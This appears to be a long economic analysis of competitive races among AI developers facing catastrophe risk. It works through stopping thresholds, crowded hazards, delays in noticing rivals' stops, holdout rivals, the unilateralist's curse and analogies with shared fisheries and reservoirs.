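In the contest for customers, a rival's progress always raises a developer's proportional gain, because it reduces the developer's share and leaves more customers to win back. In the example, a developer with 5% of the market has a proportional gain of 1.25, compared with 0.8 for one with half the market. The smaller developer's gain may be tiny in money, but it accepts more risk, mainly because it has so little to lose.

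Research on patent races suggests that a developer in that position might give up instead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) describes earlier models in which the outcome of research is certain and the leader can behave like a monopolist and still keep its rival out, however small its lead. In other models, past research doesn't affect a firm's current chance of success, so no firm can pull ahead and all of them compete hard until one makes the discovery.

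The floor and the ceiling would still hold if developers that fell behind were discouraged. Both developers advance at the same speed until one stops, so the last active developer is never behind its rival. The proofs therefore need the assumption only for developers that are level or ahead: a leader must be at least as keen to continue with a rival close behind as with one far behind.

That could fail if the main prize goes to a developer with a very large lead, such as one big enough to shut everyone else out of the market. Suppose the proportional gain is 0.5 against a level rival but 0.9 against one that is far behind. With the hazard from the contest, the stopping rule gives 2.29 for level rivals and 3.76 for a developer whose rival is far behind. A rival that kept up would then make the race safer. The ceiling would also stop being a reliable limit, because the last active developer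 might continue past 2.29 in the hope of gaining the decisive lead.

Sales data for AI models give some support to the idea of a contest. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. A typical frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies take about four fifths of the lost share.

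Zhang and colleagues find that, on average across twelve uses, a model's share falls at a rate equal to customers' sensitivity to capability multiplied by the growth in rivals' capability. The contest has the same form, since a developer that stops loses share at a rate of γ times its rival's speed times its rival's share. This makes the contest's account of what a developer loses by stopping first look realistic, at least for this market.

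In the same data, γ varies widely by task. A frontier model's share halves in about nine weeks in programming and about seven months in role-play. In translation the share doesn't fall, which corresponds to γ = 0, where a rival makes no difference to the stopping level. A developer that earned most of its money from programming would have a much stronger reason to keep going than one that sold translation.

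Customers on OpenRouter can switch models more easily than most, so the figures probably overstate how fast a developer would lose its whole business. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter alongside Microsoft's Azure cloud service and found more loyalty. Even among firms that used several models, most gave more than 90% of their usage to one. Anthropic's new Sonnet models mainly took customers from earlier Sonnet models and had little effect on other companies' models. For role-play and translation, customers mostly chose models well below the frontier.

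The two studies differ on how much business rivals take from each other. Zhang and colleagues attribute only a tenth to a third of a model's lost share to its own developer's later models. Their data run to October 2026, and the market may have become more competitive since Demirer and colleagues studied it. The difference may also come from the methods, because Zhang and colleagues estimate substitution with a model of demand, while Demirer and colleagues look at how sales changed after particular launches.

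A developer's revenue can also stay nearly level after its market share collapses. Among frontier models still on sale a year later, median revenue was only 8% lower, because the market had grown about twelvefold. Such growth would reduce the loss from stopping. It wouldn't change the stopping rule, provided it raised every developer's profit by the same proportion, because better technology would then bring the same proportional gain in a large market as in a small one.

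Neither study tests whether a closer rival makes the next step more valuable. The demand model that Zhang and colleagues use has this property built in, as the contest does, so its good fit is only indirect evidence. A direct test would compare how much a similar improvement raised a developer's profit with rivals close behind and with rivals far behind. That requires profit data, but both studies measure only sales or usage.

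### Unknown hazards, variable speeds and lasting danger

The developers in the baseline know exactly how dangerous each level is. If both believed the hazard in the contest was half its true value, they would put the ceiling at 5.20 instead of 3.47, and the chance of disaster by that level would be 97%. Adding developers could make such mistakes more dangerous if their estimates differed, because the most optimistic one might continue after all the others had stopped.

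When the hazard is known, firms also have nothing to learn about it from a rival. In the model of Choi and colleagues, the industry survives its accidents, and some firms delay their own release to learn from a competitor's. Competition can then lead to too few releases instead of too many.

Developers in the baseline also can't slow down without stopping altogether. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, lets two firms choose their speed. In the equilibria where behaviour depends only on the current state of the race, the firms race when the disaster risk is low and both hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels, either can happen. This is similar to the baseline, where stopping becomes possible once the hazard is high enough. The similarity suggests that the basic pattern doesn't depend on stops being permanent.

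The end of all danger after the last stop matters more. In Fudenberg and Koh's extension with a permanent hazard, a developer that stops has a business worth π/(r + λ) instead of π/r. Stopping only prevents the danger from growing, so the rule becomes to continue while

g > λ′/(r + λ)

where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. In the contest example, the hazard grows by 40% per unit of time, so the right-hand side can never exceed 0.4. Two neck-and-neck developers have a gain of 0.8, and the ceiling disappears. This doesn't prove that they would race for ever, because the ceiling is only an upper limit, but nothing in the result now guarantees a stop.

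A developer with no rival would still stop. At a discount rate of 0.1, its gain of 0.3 meets the new limit at level 1.01, coincidentally the same level as before. But stopping there would be far less reassuring than in the baseline, because the hazard would stay at 0.3 per unit of time and disaster would eventually be certain.

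## Does a crowded frontier make the race end sooner?

If every active developer adds its own danger, two developers at the same frontier face a higher hazard than one. This tends to make one of them leave earlier, but its exit lowers the hazard for the other, which then has more reason to continue. The race can therefore end at a lower level of technology and still be more likely to end in disaster than if the hazard depended only on the frontier.

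In the contest for customers, for example, the solo hazard is still 0.2e^(0.4t). Under full additivity, the hazard is 0.4e^(0.4t) while two developers are active and falls to the solo hazard when one leaves. As before, each developer sees immediately when the other stops.

### Why the upper limit depends only on the solo hazard

Doubling the solo hazard lowered the two developers' ceiling from 3.47 to 1.73, because the hazard stays doubled after a rival leaves. Adding a second developer with a fully additive hazard also doubles the danger, but only until one of them leaves, so the ceiling stays at 3.47.

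In their online appendix, Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium all developers have stopped by the first level t at which

D log π(t, …, t) ≤ λ(t,1)

The left side is the proportional gain of a developer whose rivals are all level with it, and the right side is the solo hazard. The crowded hazard λ(t,k) does not appear in either.

The proof works backward from the last active developer, as in the baseline. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, reach the ceiling safely.

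If only C is still active, it faces the solo hazard. Its gain no longer exceeds that hazard, so C stops.

When B and C are both active, B knows that C will stop if B does. The ceiling on B's payoff from continuing already assumes the best case, which now includes a hazard no higher than if B were alone. Any extra hazard from C's presence can only make continuing worse, so B stops.

With all three active, the same comparison tells A to stop, and so on for any number of developers.

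The proof's only assumption about the crowded hazard is that it is at least as high as the solo hazard. If a second developer multiplied the hazard by ten instead of two, the proven upper limit would still be 3.47. The number of developers affects the limit only through profits, as it did with a frontier-only hazard.

The result would need a different proof if rivals made each other safer, for instance by sharing warnings. Advancing alone would then no longer be the best case, because a developer might face less danger if a rival were advancing too.

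### The last developer still reaches the floor

The online appendix gives no lower limit for additive hazards. Fudenberg and Koh's baseline argument for the single-developer floor can be extended to this case, though the extension is unpublished.

If A stops below the floor, B faces only the solo hazard. The baseline argument then applies unchanged, so B continues at least to the floor.

In the baseline, a joint stop below the floor was unstable because either developer would rather wait an instant and then continue alone. Here, the developer that waits faces the crowded hazard during that instant. But it can make this risk as small as it likes by waiting less, without reducing the benefit of continuing alone, so the joint stop is still unstable. The same holds if the two developers choose their stopping dates at random.

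With two developers, the floor is therefore 1.91, however dangerous a second developer is. With three, it is about 2.20, because a leader with two rivals stuck at the start has more customers to win. The argument works for three or more developers if each plans a definite stopping date. Random dates would be harder to handle, because when one developer changes its plan, the others may switch to a different equilibrium in response.

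Crowding can therefore drive out every developer but one, but it can't make the last one stop below the floor.

### When the first developer leaves

The frontier's final position between the floor and the ceiling depends on when the first developer leaves. Let C(s) be the value of a developer's business just after it leaves at level s, given that its rival will continue alone for a while. Only one developer is active after that exit, so C(s) depends on the solo hazard, not the crowded one.

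If the developer delays its exit by a short time h, the value of its business changes by about

h × [π(s,s) + C′(s) − (r + λ(s,2)) × C(s)]

The first term is the profit the developer earns during the delay. The second is the benefit of leaving with better technology. The third is the loss from waiting, which arises because later profits count for less and a disaster may occur while both developers are active.

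The crowded hazard appears only once, with a minus sign, so raising it makes waiting less attractive at every level. A developer expected to leave first will therefore leave at the same level or earlier. Its rival also stops no later than before, because a competitor that left at a lower level has fewer customers left to lose. With two developers, crowding therefore ends the race sooner or leaves its end unchanged. This, too, is an extension of the model and not one of Fudenberg and Koh's results.

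The next table applies this to the contest, with a discount rate of 0.1. It shows equilibria in which both developers know which of them will leave first.

| Hazard with two active, compared with one | First exit | Final frontier | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same (frontier-only) | 3.47 | 3.47 | 78% |
| 1.5 times | 2.8 | 3.2 | 84% |
| 2 times (full additivity) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 81% |
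| 10 times | 0 | 1.91 | 44% |

Under full additivity, the final frontier falls from 3.47 to 2.8, but the chance of disaster rises slightly, from 78% to 81%. Stopping earlier does not make up for the greater danger before the first exit. The two developers accumulate a risk of about 1.23 while both are active, and the remaining developer adds another 0.41.

Crowding makes this race safer only when it raises the danger enough to make one developer leave early. If two developers are ten times as dangerous as one, a developer leaves immediately and the other continues alone. At 1.5 times, the second developer still adds a good deal of danger, but neither leaves early, and the chance of disaster is the highest in the table.

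The worst case under full additivity is that both developers race all the way to 3.47. The cumulative risk would then be 2 × 1.5 = 3, which gives a 95% chance of disaster. This is not an equilibrium, because each developer would expect 1.42 times the starting prize A₀, while one that left at 2.0 would expect 1.68 times. With a frontier-only hazard, staying had the higher expected value, so neither developer wanted to leave before the ceiling.

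The developer that stays expects a payoff of about 3.3 times A₀, much more than the one that leaves, so each would prefer the other to leave first. Because the two are identical, the model doesn't determine which one leaves. There may also be equilibria in which both stay longer and leave at random dates, and these are more dangerous. For example, if neither leaves until level 3, the remaining developer continues to 3.26 and the chance of disaster is 92%. Neither would leave before level 2.0, because waiting until then gives a higher expected payoff whether or not the other leaves in the meantime. Under full additivity, the lowest chance of disaster in any equilibrium of this example is therefore 81%.

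### Can leaving make the others bolder?

In the July 2026 version of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh conjectured that stopping first "might embolden one's competitors to race for longer", because an exit leaves fewer developers at the frontier and lowers the hazard for those who remain. The August version omits this conjecture and contains the proved upper limit for additive hazards.

The conjecture concerns a slightly different danger, which depends on how advanced every developer is. A second developer close behind the leader adds almost as much danger as the leader. When the second developer stops, its contribution fades gradually as the leader pulls away, rather than disappearing at once as it would with an additive hazard.

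In the fully additive example, the hazard drops from 0.89 to 0.45 when A leaves at level 2.0. B's proportional gain is then 0.8, so B would have stopped immediately had the hazard stayed at 0.89. Because the hazard drops, B continues to level 2.8 and runs a further 34% chance of disaster on the way.

A rival's exit may encourage B to go further than it would have under the crowded hazard, but not past the proved upper limit. That limit is calculated from the solo hazard, so it already accounts for all the danger removed when rivals leave.

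Leaving early reduces the danger immediately and also makes B stop sooner. B stops at level 2.8 if A leaves at 2.0, but at 3.26 if A leaves at 3. However, A can't use the threat of a high crowded hazard to make B stop at the same time, because A's own exit removes that threat.

With three or more developers, the upper limit doesn't determine who leaves when. Under full additivity, the first exit from a group of five cuts the hazard by only a fifth, and its effect on the other four depends on which of them expects to leave next. Working that out would require a model of the whole sequence of exits.

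Both limits also depend on stops being permanent. In the July version, Fudenberg and Koh pointed out that if developers could restart, the threat of a restart might keep everyone stopped well below the ceiling or sustain a race beyond it. A developer tempted to exploit its rival's exit would then have to consider that the rival might return.

### What the developers would choose together

Under a common rule that sets one stopping level for both developers, the proportional gain is again only 0.3, the growth of the prize. With full additivity, the hazard when both are active is already 0.4 at the start, so the best common level is zero. Both stop immediately, and each keeps a business worth 5 times A₀, compared with the 1.7 and 3.3 times A₀ they expect without a rule.

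Even if a second developer added only half the hazard of a lone developer, the combined hazard at the start would be 0.3. That is just enough to cancel the gain, so both developers would still stop immediately.

A joint owner can also close one development programme, continue with the other and serve the whole market with the result. The hazard then starts at only 0.2, so it is worth continuing to level 1.01, with a 22% chance of disaster. The joint owner expects 10.5 times A₀, compared with a total of 10 times A₀ for two developers that stop immediately.

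A common rule, which treats both developers alike, leads to the same level as a joint owner, 1.01, when the hazard is frontier-only. The two differ when the hazard is additive, because the joint owner can remove the extra danger without giving up progress. In this example, the common rule is safer but less profitable. People outside the industry, whose losses the model leaves out, might well prefer the rule.

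The crowded hazard gives both developers a strong reason to want a joint stop, but the rule would have to bind them both. If they merely agreed to stop at once, either could break the agreement and continue alone to 1.91, facing only the solo hazard.

### When a higher hazard prolongs the race

If the danger outlasts the last stop, a developer that has stopped has a business worth π/(r + λ). One more step raises π at the proportional rate g and the denominator at the proportional rate λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the growth of the hazard. This gives the earlier rule, that continuing pays as long as

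g > λ′/(r + λ)

If the hazard is severe but flat, λ′ is zero, and any increase in profit justifies continuing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, however many developers there are, all have stopped by the first level at which the gain against rivals at the same level no longer exceeds λ′/(r + λ). No such level exists when the hazard is flat.

A higher hazard can even raise the limit. The contest's original hazard grows too slowly to show this, because the ceiling disappears when the danger is permanent. A second example instead uses a hazard of 0.01e^t, which starts low and grows quickly, with the same gain of 0.8 and discount rate of 0.1. A constant 0.2 is then added to the hazard at every level.

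| Ceiling | Hazard 0.01e^t | Hazard 0.2 + 0.01e^t |
|---|---|---|
| Danger ends with the last stop | 4.38 | 4.09 |
| Danger is permanent | 3.69 | 4.79 |

The extra hazard lowers the ceiling when stopping ends the danger, because the developers have more danger to escape by stopping. When the danger is permanent, the ceiling rises instead, because the extra hazard makes their businesses less valuable and so less worth protecting. In the July version, Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

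The first column shows that permanent danger can make developers more careful than they would be if stopping ended the danger. While the hazard is low, they have valuable businesses to protect, and they can never undo any danger they add.

The effect matters for crowding because some of the danger from each developer may remain after it stops. Suppose each developer holds a model that others could steal, and this adds a constant amount to everyone's hazard. More developers would then raise the ceiling even if they had no effect on profits. The first developer to leave would also have less reason to do so early, since its exit would remove less of the danger.

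### Fisheries and reservoirs that can collapse

Economists studied a similar problem in natural resources before they turned to AI. When several users share a fish stock or a freshwater reservoir, overuse may ruin it for all of them. In models of this problem, the threat of collapse often makes users more careful than they would be without it, but a larger group facing the same threat is usually less careful than a smaller one.

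Even a single manager doesn't always respond to such a threat with caution. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010) studied a manager who may trigger a lasting change in how a resource grows. If harvesting affects the probability of the change, the manager keeps a larger stock than without the threat. Restraint makes the change less likely, which is similar to a developer's reason for stopping.

In *Strategic Exploitation of a Common Resource under Environmental Risk*, Fesselmeyer and Santugini (2009) added rival users, who harvest from a shared stock. Whatever they leave grows back, but in each period the resource may permanently become slower to renew itself. The model assumes that nobody can influence the probability of this change.

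Users respond by taking less, because they want a larger stock in reserve if growth slows. A planner acting for the whole group would cut the harvest by more, since each user ignores how its own restraint benefits the others. The threat therefore widens the gap between how much users take and what would be best for the group.

Their formula can be used to see how much the number of users matters. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the stock is measured as a fraction of its natural maximum, and what remains after the harvest grows to its square root. A remaining stock of 0.25, for example, grows to 0.5. After the change it would grow only to about 0.29. If the chance of such a change rises from zero to 10% a period, harvests respond as follows:

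| | Share harvested without the threat | Share harvested with it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 55% | 42% |
| Two users | 71% | 59% |
| Five users | 86% | 78% |

The planner, the two users and the five users all harvest less under the threat, but the five users cut back least. Two users take 1.29 times the planner's harvest before the threat and 1.41 times under it.

If users fear that the fish will become less valuable, they harvest more now, which is the opposite of their response to the threat of slower stock growth. A permanent background hazard similarly weakens a developer's reason for restraint, because it lowers the value of what restraint would protect.

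Nobody in this model can prevent the change, so it leaves out a developer's main reason to stop. Fesselmeyer and Santugini expected more free-riding if users had some control over the probability, but later results were more encouraging. Sakamoto (2014), in *Dynamic resource management under the risk of regime shifts*, let the risk depend on users' behaviour. According to Diekert's (2017) survey of this research, *Threatening thresholds?*, Sakamoto showed that the threat can make rival users more cautious too. Diekert also describes a model by Miller and Nkuiya (2016) in which a risk that users can influence leads to larger cooperating groups, and sometimes to full cooperation.

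Diekert's own model is closer to a technology race. In it, a reservoir refills completely every year but is ruined for good if total use exceeds a threshold. Every user adds to the total and so contributes to the danger, as every active developer does under an additive hazard.

If everyone knows the threshold, fear of collapse can be enough to keep users from exceeding it. Each user compares getting a share of the safe amount every year with a single chance to grab whatever the others leave. With more users, each share is smaller, so grabbing becomes more tempting. In an example with a discount factor of 0.8 and utility equal to the square root of consumption, preserving the reservoir is best for the group if the safe amount is at least 4% of capacity. For restraint to be an equilibrium, the safe amount must be at least 8% of capacity with two users, 17% with five and 29% with ten.

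If the threshold is hidden, users have to decide how far to exceed the amount they know is safe. Diekert finds that they either make the whole increase in one step or make none. Splitting the increase into several steps would delay the benefit without reducing the total chance of crossing the threshold. If they don't cross it, they stay at the new level.

Suppose users know that taking 30% of capacity is safe and that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere above that. In Diekert's more cautious equilibrium, his formula gives these results:

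| Number of users | Total use after the step | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 13% |
| 2 | 45% | 21% |
| 5 | 63% | 46% |
| 10 | 92% | 88% |

Each user keeps the immediate benefit of its own extra consumption, while all of them share the risk. But a step that turns out to be safe also shows everyone that they can use more, and each user ignores this benefit to the others, so a group could in principle test the limit too little. In Diekert's example, the shared risk has the stronger effect, and larger groups always take larger steps.

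Users also take less risk when a larger amount is already known to be safe, because they have more to lose, as do developers with valuable businesses. If the known safe amount were 50% of capacity instead of 30%, one or two users would take no further risk, and the chance of collapse with five users would fall from 46% to 8%.

Diekert considers a mine that rival users would normally empty too quickly and that may cave in if they extract too much at once. The threat of a cave-in can slow them enough to raise their expected payoffs, even after allowing for the chance of collapse.

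But the model with a hidden threshold always has a second equilibrium, in which everyone takes as much as possible because they expect the others to do the same. Users choose at the same time, so none can hold back, see whether the others follow, and then adjust. When developers see each other's stops immediately, they have that opportunity, and it rules out racing past the ceiling. Diekert finds that caution is fairly robust even without it. In his example with ten users, caution is still the better choice over a wide range of starting levels when there is a 50% chance that all the others will take as much as they can.

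## What if a stop is noticed late, or one rival never stops?

A developer at the ceiling can safely stop if its rival sees the stop and follows at once. If the news takes time to arrive, the developer that stopped loses customers and stays exposed to disaster while its rival carries on. Both developers can end up racing until disaster strikes if the news is slow enough, or if they suspect a rival would never stop. Adding developers usually makes both problems worse, unless each active developer adds so much danger of its own that leaving is worthwhile even if nobody follows.

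### Why each developer would rather stop second

In the second half of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each developer learns of its rival's stop only after a random detection lag. A developer that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still advancing or has already stopped. News of a stop arrives at a constant rate ω, so the average lag is 1/ω. The news is always true, but it does not include the date of the stop.

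Their main example isolates the effect of the lag. A developer at level x with a rival at level y earns

π = e^(αx − βy)

A developer's own progress raises its profit at the proportional rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. (This β is unrelated to the β in the contest for customers.) The hazard depends only on the frontier and is a constant λ, which is higher than α. The developers are therefore at their ceiling from the start, and both would stop immediately if each could learn instantly that the other had stopped.

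Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. At a hazard of 1, a race that nobody stops lasts one unit of time on average before disaster. (These values break one of the paper's stated conditions, that r exceed α − β, but the formulas used here don't need it.) If the average lag is half a unit, so that ω = 2, a developer's business has these values, as multiples of its current profit per unit of time:

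| | Value |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10.0 |
| The rival has just stopped, and the developer stops when it hears | 8.1 |
| The developer stops now, and the rival stops when it hears | 6.3 |
| Neither ever stops | 1.2 |

Both developers would like to stop together. If one has to stop first, each wants it to be the other, because the one that stops later gains ground in the meantime. Economists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which delay harms everyone but whoever gives in first does worse than whoever holds out.

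### How slow the news must be for the race never to end

Suppose a developer expects its rival to continue until it hears of a stop. If neither ever stops, the developer's profit grows at rate α − β, while discounting and the hazard reduce its value at rate r + λ. Racing forever is therefore worth

1/(r + λ − α + β)

If the developer stops, its profit shrinks at rate β and the hazard continues until the news arrives. From then on the business is safe and worth 1/r times its profit. Putting these together, stopping first is worth

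(1 + ω/r)/(ω + r + λ + β)

The two values are equal when

ω = rα/(λ − α + β)

Fudenberg and Koh prove that this is the exact threshold in the example. Above it, both developers stop in finite time in every equilibrium. At or below it, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster. Below the threshold there are also equilibria in which both stop, so slow news of a stop doesn't make an endless race inevitable.

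With the illustrative values, the threshold is 1/15, which corresponds to an average lag of 15 units. The race would last only one unit on average, so at the threshold the news has a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before disaster. Stopping is still worth trying at those odds because a joint stop is worth 8.5 times as much as racing on.

Developers have to notice a stop sooner when the hazard is only slightly higher than the gain. Lowering the hazard from 1 to 0.55 cuts the longest average lag that rules out an endless race from 15 units to 6. Impatience also shortens this lag, because impatient developers put less value on the safe profits that follow a joint stop. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts it from 15 units to 3.

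In the contest for customers, by contrast, the hazard keeps rising. With a discount rate of 0.1, the same comparison shows that stopping first at the ceiling of 3.47 is better than racing forever unless the average lag in noticing a stop exceeds about 11 units. As the hazard rises further, stopping first becomes better even with longer lags. An endless race therefore cannot be an equilibrium in that contest at any detection rate above zero, although the frontier can still move well past the ceiling when detection is slow.

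### How far fast news lets the race overshoot

Even when news of a stop travels fast enough to end the race, the race may not end at the ceiling, because each developer may hold out for the other to stop first. But faster news makes holding out less rewarding. In the example, with an average lag of 0.01 units, stopping second is worth only about 0.07 more than stopping first, and each developer loses about that much if both delay by 0.01 units. Long standoffs are therefore irrational when detection is fast.

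Fudenberg and Koh turn this reasoning into a limit on the average overshoot, meaning how far the frontier goes past the ceiling. The limit holds in every equilibrium:

average overshoot ≤ 1/ω + eL/(k(ω − ω*)), where ω* = eL(r + L)/k

Here k is the smallest proportional rate at which a level rival's progress lowers profit beyond the ceiling, and L is the largest combined rate of hazard and loss to a rival. In the example, k = 0.25 and L = 1.25, so ω* is about 18. The limit applies only when ω is higher than ω*, so the average lag must be shorter than about 0.054 units.

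| Average lag | Limit on average overshoot | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.45 | 36% |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 0.001 | 0.015 | 1.5% |

The actual overshoot may be much smaller, because the limit has to cover the worst equilibrium and the proof uses rough approximations. For lags between 0.054 and 15 units, both developers eventually stop, but the formula gives no limit on how long they take.

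The formula doesn't cover the contest for customers either, because it requires a finite L and the hazard in that contest rises without limit. But the added risk from any given overshoot is easy to calculate. The chance of disaster is 78% at the ceiling, 79% if the frontier goes 0.1 units past it, 86% at half a unit past and 92% at a full unit past.

With more than two developers, the danger continues until the last one hears the news and stops. Suppose one developer stops and each of the others independently stops as soon as it hears, after an average lag of 0.1 units. With the constant hazard of 1, the chance of disaster before the last stop is 9% with two developers, 13% with three and 18% with five. This extension is optimistic, because a developer that hears of one stop may prefer to wait for others to stop first.

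### When leaving pays even if nobody follows

So far, the hazard has been the same whether one developer is active or two. The model can be extended to a crowded hazard by writing λ₁ for the hazard with one active developer and λ₂ for the hazard with two. Racing forever now exposes both developers to λ₂, while a developer that stops first faces only λ₁ until its rival hears. Repeating the earlier calculation gives the threshold

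ω = r(α − (λ₂ − λ₁))/(λ₂ − α + β)

as long as λ₁ is higher than α and the numerator is positive. This formula is an extension and does not appear in the paper. With λ₁ = 1 and the other values unchanged, it gives:

| Crowded hazard λ₂ | Threshold detection rate | Average lag at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (frontier-only) | 0.067 | 15 |
| 1.2 | 0.032 | 32 |
| 1.4 | 0.009 | 115 |
| 1.5 or more | 0 | no limit |

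A second source of danger makes stopping easier because one developer's stop lowers the hazard even if its rival continues. Once λ₂ − λ₁ exceeds α, a developer does better by stopping immediately, whatever its rival does. Staying adds more to the hazard than to profit if the rival is still active, and if the rival has already stopped, staying maintains a hazard of λ₁, which also exceeds the gain. Both developers therefore stop at once, even if neither would ever learn that the other had stopped.

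Under full additivity, this condition always holds in the example, because λ₂ − λ₁ equals λ₁, which exceeds the gain. Delays in noticing a stop therefore matter most when the danger depends mainly on the frontier, because a stop that rivals don't match then achieves nothing.

The argument applies only once the solo hazard exceeds the gain, which is not the case at the start of the contest for customers.

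### A rival that may never stop

A developer may also fear that its rival would not stop even after hearing the news. Fudenberg and Koh add this possibility to the frontier-only example by assuming that each developer is rational with probability p and otherwise never stops. Neither developer knows the other's type. Two ways of stopping remain, which require different amounts of trust.

The developers may expect all rational types to stop at a known date. When that date arrives, a developer can stop as expected or continue until it hears that its rival has stopped. With an average lag of two units, stopping is worth 10 if the rival stops too, compared with 5.5 for waiting. If the rival never stops, stopping is worth 0.74, compared with 1.18 for racing on. Stopping is therefore better if

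p × 4.5 ≥ (1 − p) × 0.44

which holds when p is at least about 9%.

Alternatively, one developer can stop first and hope the other follows when it hears the news. Stopping first is worth 3.2 if the rival is rational and 0.74 if the rival never stops. Racing forever is worth 1.18, so stopping first is better only if p, the probability that the rival is rational, is at least 17%.

At medium trust, between these two values, both immediate stopping and endless racing are equilibria. Below 9%, the developers race to disaster in every equilibrium. Above 17%, endless racing by both is no longer an equilibrium, although there is still a small chance that two rational developers fail to stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this chance is at most the square of the ratio of the threshold odds to the actual odds. At a lag of two units, this upper bound is 4.4% if each developer gives the other an even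 chance of being rational, and 0.05% if each puts the chance at 90%.

Faster news of a stop makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. But developers also lose less by waiting for confirmation, which tempts them to break an expected joint stop.

| Average lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 17% |
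| 1 | 12% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 5% |

Faster detection can therefore make stopping impossible before making it possible again. Suppose each developer thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If a stop takes more than 2.3 units of time to notice on average, they can stop together. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is an endless race. If it takes less than 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Even instant detection would not help if the chance of a rational rival were below about 5%.

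This reversal happens only at low levels of trust. At p = 90%, both ways of stopping are available at every lag in the table. The levels are low because racing is so dangerous in this example that stopping is worth the risk even for a small chance that everyone stops. At a hazard of 0.55 and a lag of two units, developers race forever in every equilibrium unless p is at least 44%.

### More rivals, more chances of a holdout

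If each developer is independently willing to stop with probability 0.9, then with n developers the chance that at least one of a developer's rivals never stops is 1 − 0.9^(n−1). That is 10% with two developers, 19% with three and 34% with five. For an outsider, who has to count every developer, the chances are 19% with two, 27% with three and 41% with five.

Even one rival that never stops makes disaster certain eventually. If each developer added to the hazard, the hazard would fall as the others stopped, but this would only delay the disaster.

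More rivals could also discourage the rational developers from stopping. A rough extension keeps the two-developer payoffs and treats all the rivals as a single developer that stops only if every one of them is willing. Trust is then the chance that they all are. If each rival is willing with probability 0.9, it takes more than 20 rivals to push trust below the 9% needed at a hazard of 1 and a lag of two units. At a hazard of 0.55, the trust needed rises to 44%, and eight rivals are enough to push it below that. In a small industry with fairly high trust, the rational developers would therefore still be willing to stop, and another developer matters mainly because it might be a holdout.

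As with accidents, a shared cause would weaken the effect of having more developers. If a shared belief about whether the danger was exaggerated led them all to stop or all to refuse, the chance of a holdout would stay at 10% however many there were. If five developers decided independently, each would have to be willing to stop with probability 0.974 to keep any one developer's chance of facing a holdout among the other four at 10%.

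### When the most optimistic developer decides

A developer that refuses to stop may be rational and well-meaning. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider agents who all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can take an action that affects them all. If each acts on its own judgment, the action happens more often than it should, because the agent most likely to take it is the one that most underestimates the harm.

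Suppose the next step in a race would do more harm than good, and each developer has an independent 20% chance of wrongly deciding that it is worthwhile and taking it. However good the developers' intentions, the chance that at least one takes the step is 20% with one developer, 36% with two, 49% with three and 67% with five.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity that discourages acting alone. The five developers could apply it by letting the majority decide. At least three would then have to be mistaken for the group to make the wrong decision, which has a probability of only 6%. With three developers, the probability of a mistaken majority is 10%. More developers therefore make the decision safer under majority rule, but more dangerous when each decides for itself.

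The 6% figure depends on developers judging independently and obeying the majority. Obeying the majority can also block a step that would do more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, accepts that people who underestimate the harm are the most likely to act but disputes how bad the overall effect is.

A developer that knows about the curse can also allow for it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse does not inherently affect all agents. A rational developer would ask what it should believe if it turned out to be the only one willing to go ahead. It would then demand stronger evidence of safety than it would with no rivals, and the more rivals it had, the stronger the evidence it would demand.

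### Wars of attrition with many players

If all the developers would eventually give way, adding more of them could either lengthen the standoff or have little effect on it. In *The Generalized War of Attrition*, Klemperer and Bulow study N + K firms competing for N prizes and find that the effect depends on whether a firm keeps paying after it drops out.

In one version, every firm keeps taking losses until the whole contest ends, as when companies fight over an industry standard and all suffer from the uncertainty. Each firm's exit time then doesn't depend on what the others do or on how many more firms than prizes there are. In the other version, a firm's losses stop as soon as it leaves, as in an industry that has room for only a few firms. If there are N prizes, all but N + 1 firms then drop out immediately, so with a single prize only two keep competing.

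A race with a frontier-only hazard is closer to the first version, because a developer that stops still faces the danger and loses customers. More developers would then prolong the standoff, even though each is as patient as before. The standoff lasts until only one developer remains. If each developer's exit date is equally likely to fall anywhere in a year, that takes four months on average with two developers, six with three and eight with five.

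When the hazard is additive, a developer that leaves removes part of the danger, so the race becomes more like the second version. Most developers in a large field might then leave early, as one did in the contest for customers when a second developer made the race ten times as dangerous. The race only partly matches that version, because a developer that leaves still faces danger from those that remain.

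The firms in Klemperer and Bulow's model also compete for a fixed number of prizes, whereas every developer in the race would gain from a joint stop. The model's results therefore indicate how the number of rivals might affect a standoff, but they don't prove anything about a technology race.

### What developers can learn from a rival's exit

The curse is weaker if developers learn from one another. A rival that stops may have found evidence of danger, and seeing it stop might change an optimistic developer's mind. More rivals would provide more such warnings.

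*Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game* (Murto and Välimäki, 2010) models this kind of learning. Each player is unsure whether it will benefit from staying in the game. Players that will benefit eventually receive a clear private signal, and the others never do. A player that has seen no signal becomes more pessimistic and may leave for good. Players see one another's exits but not the signals behind them.

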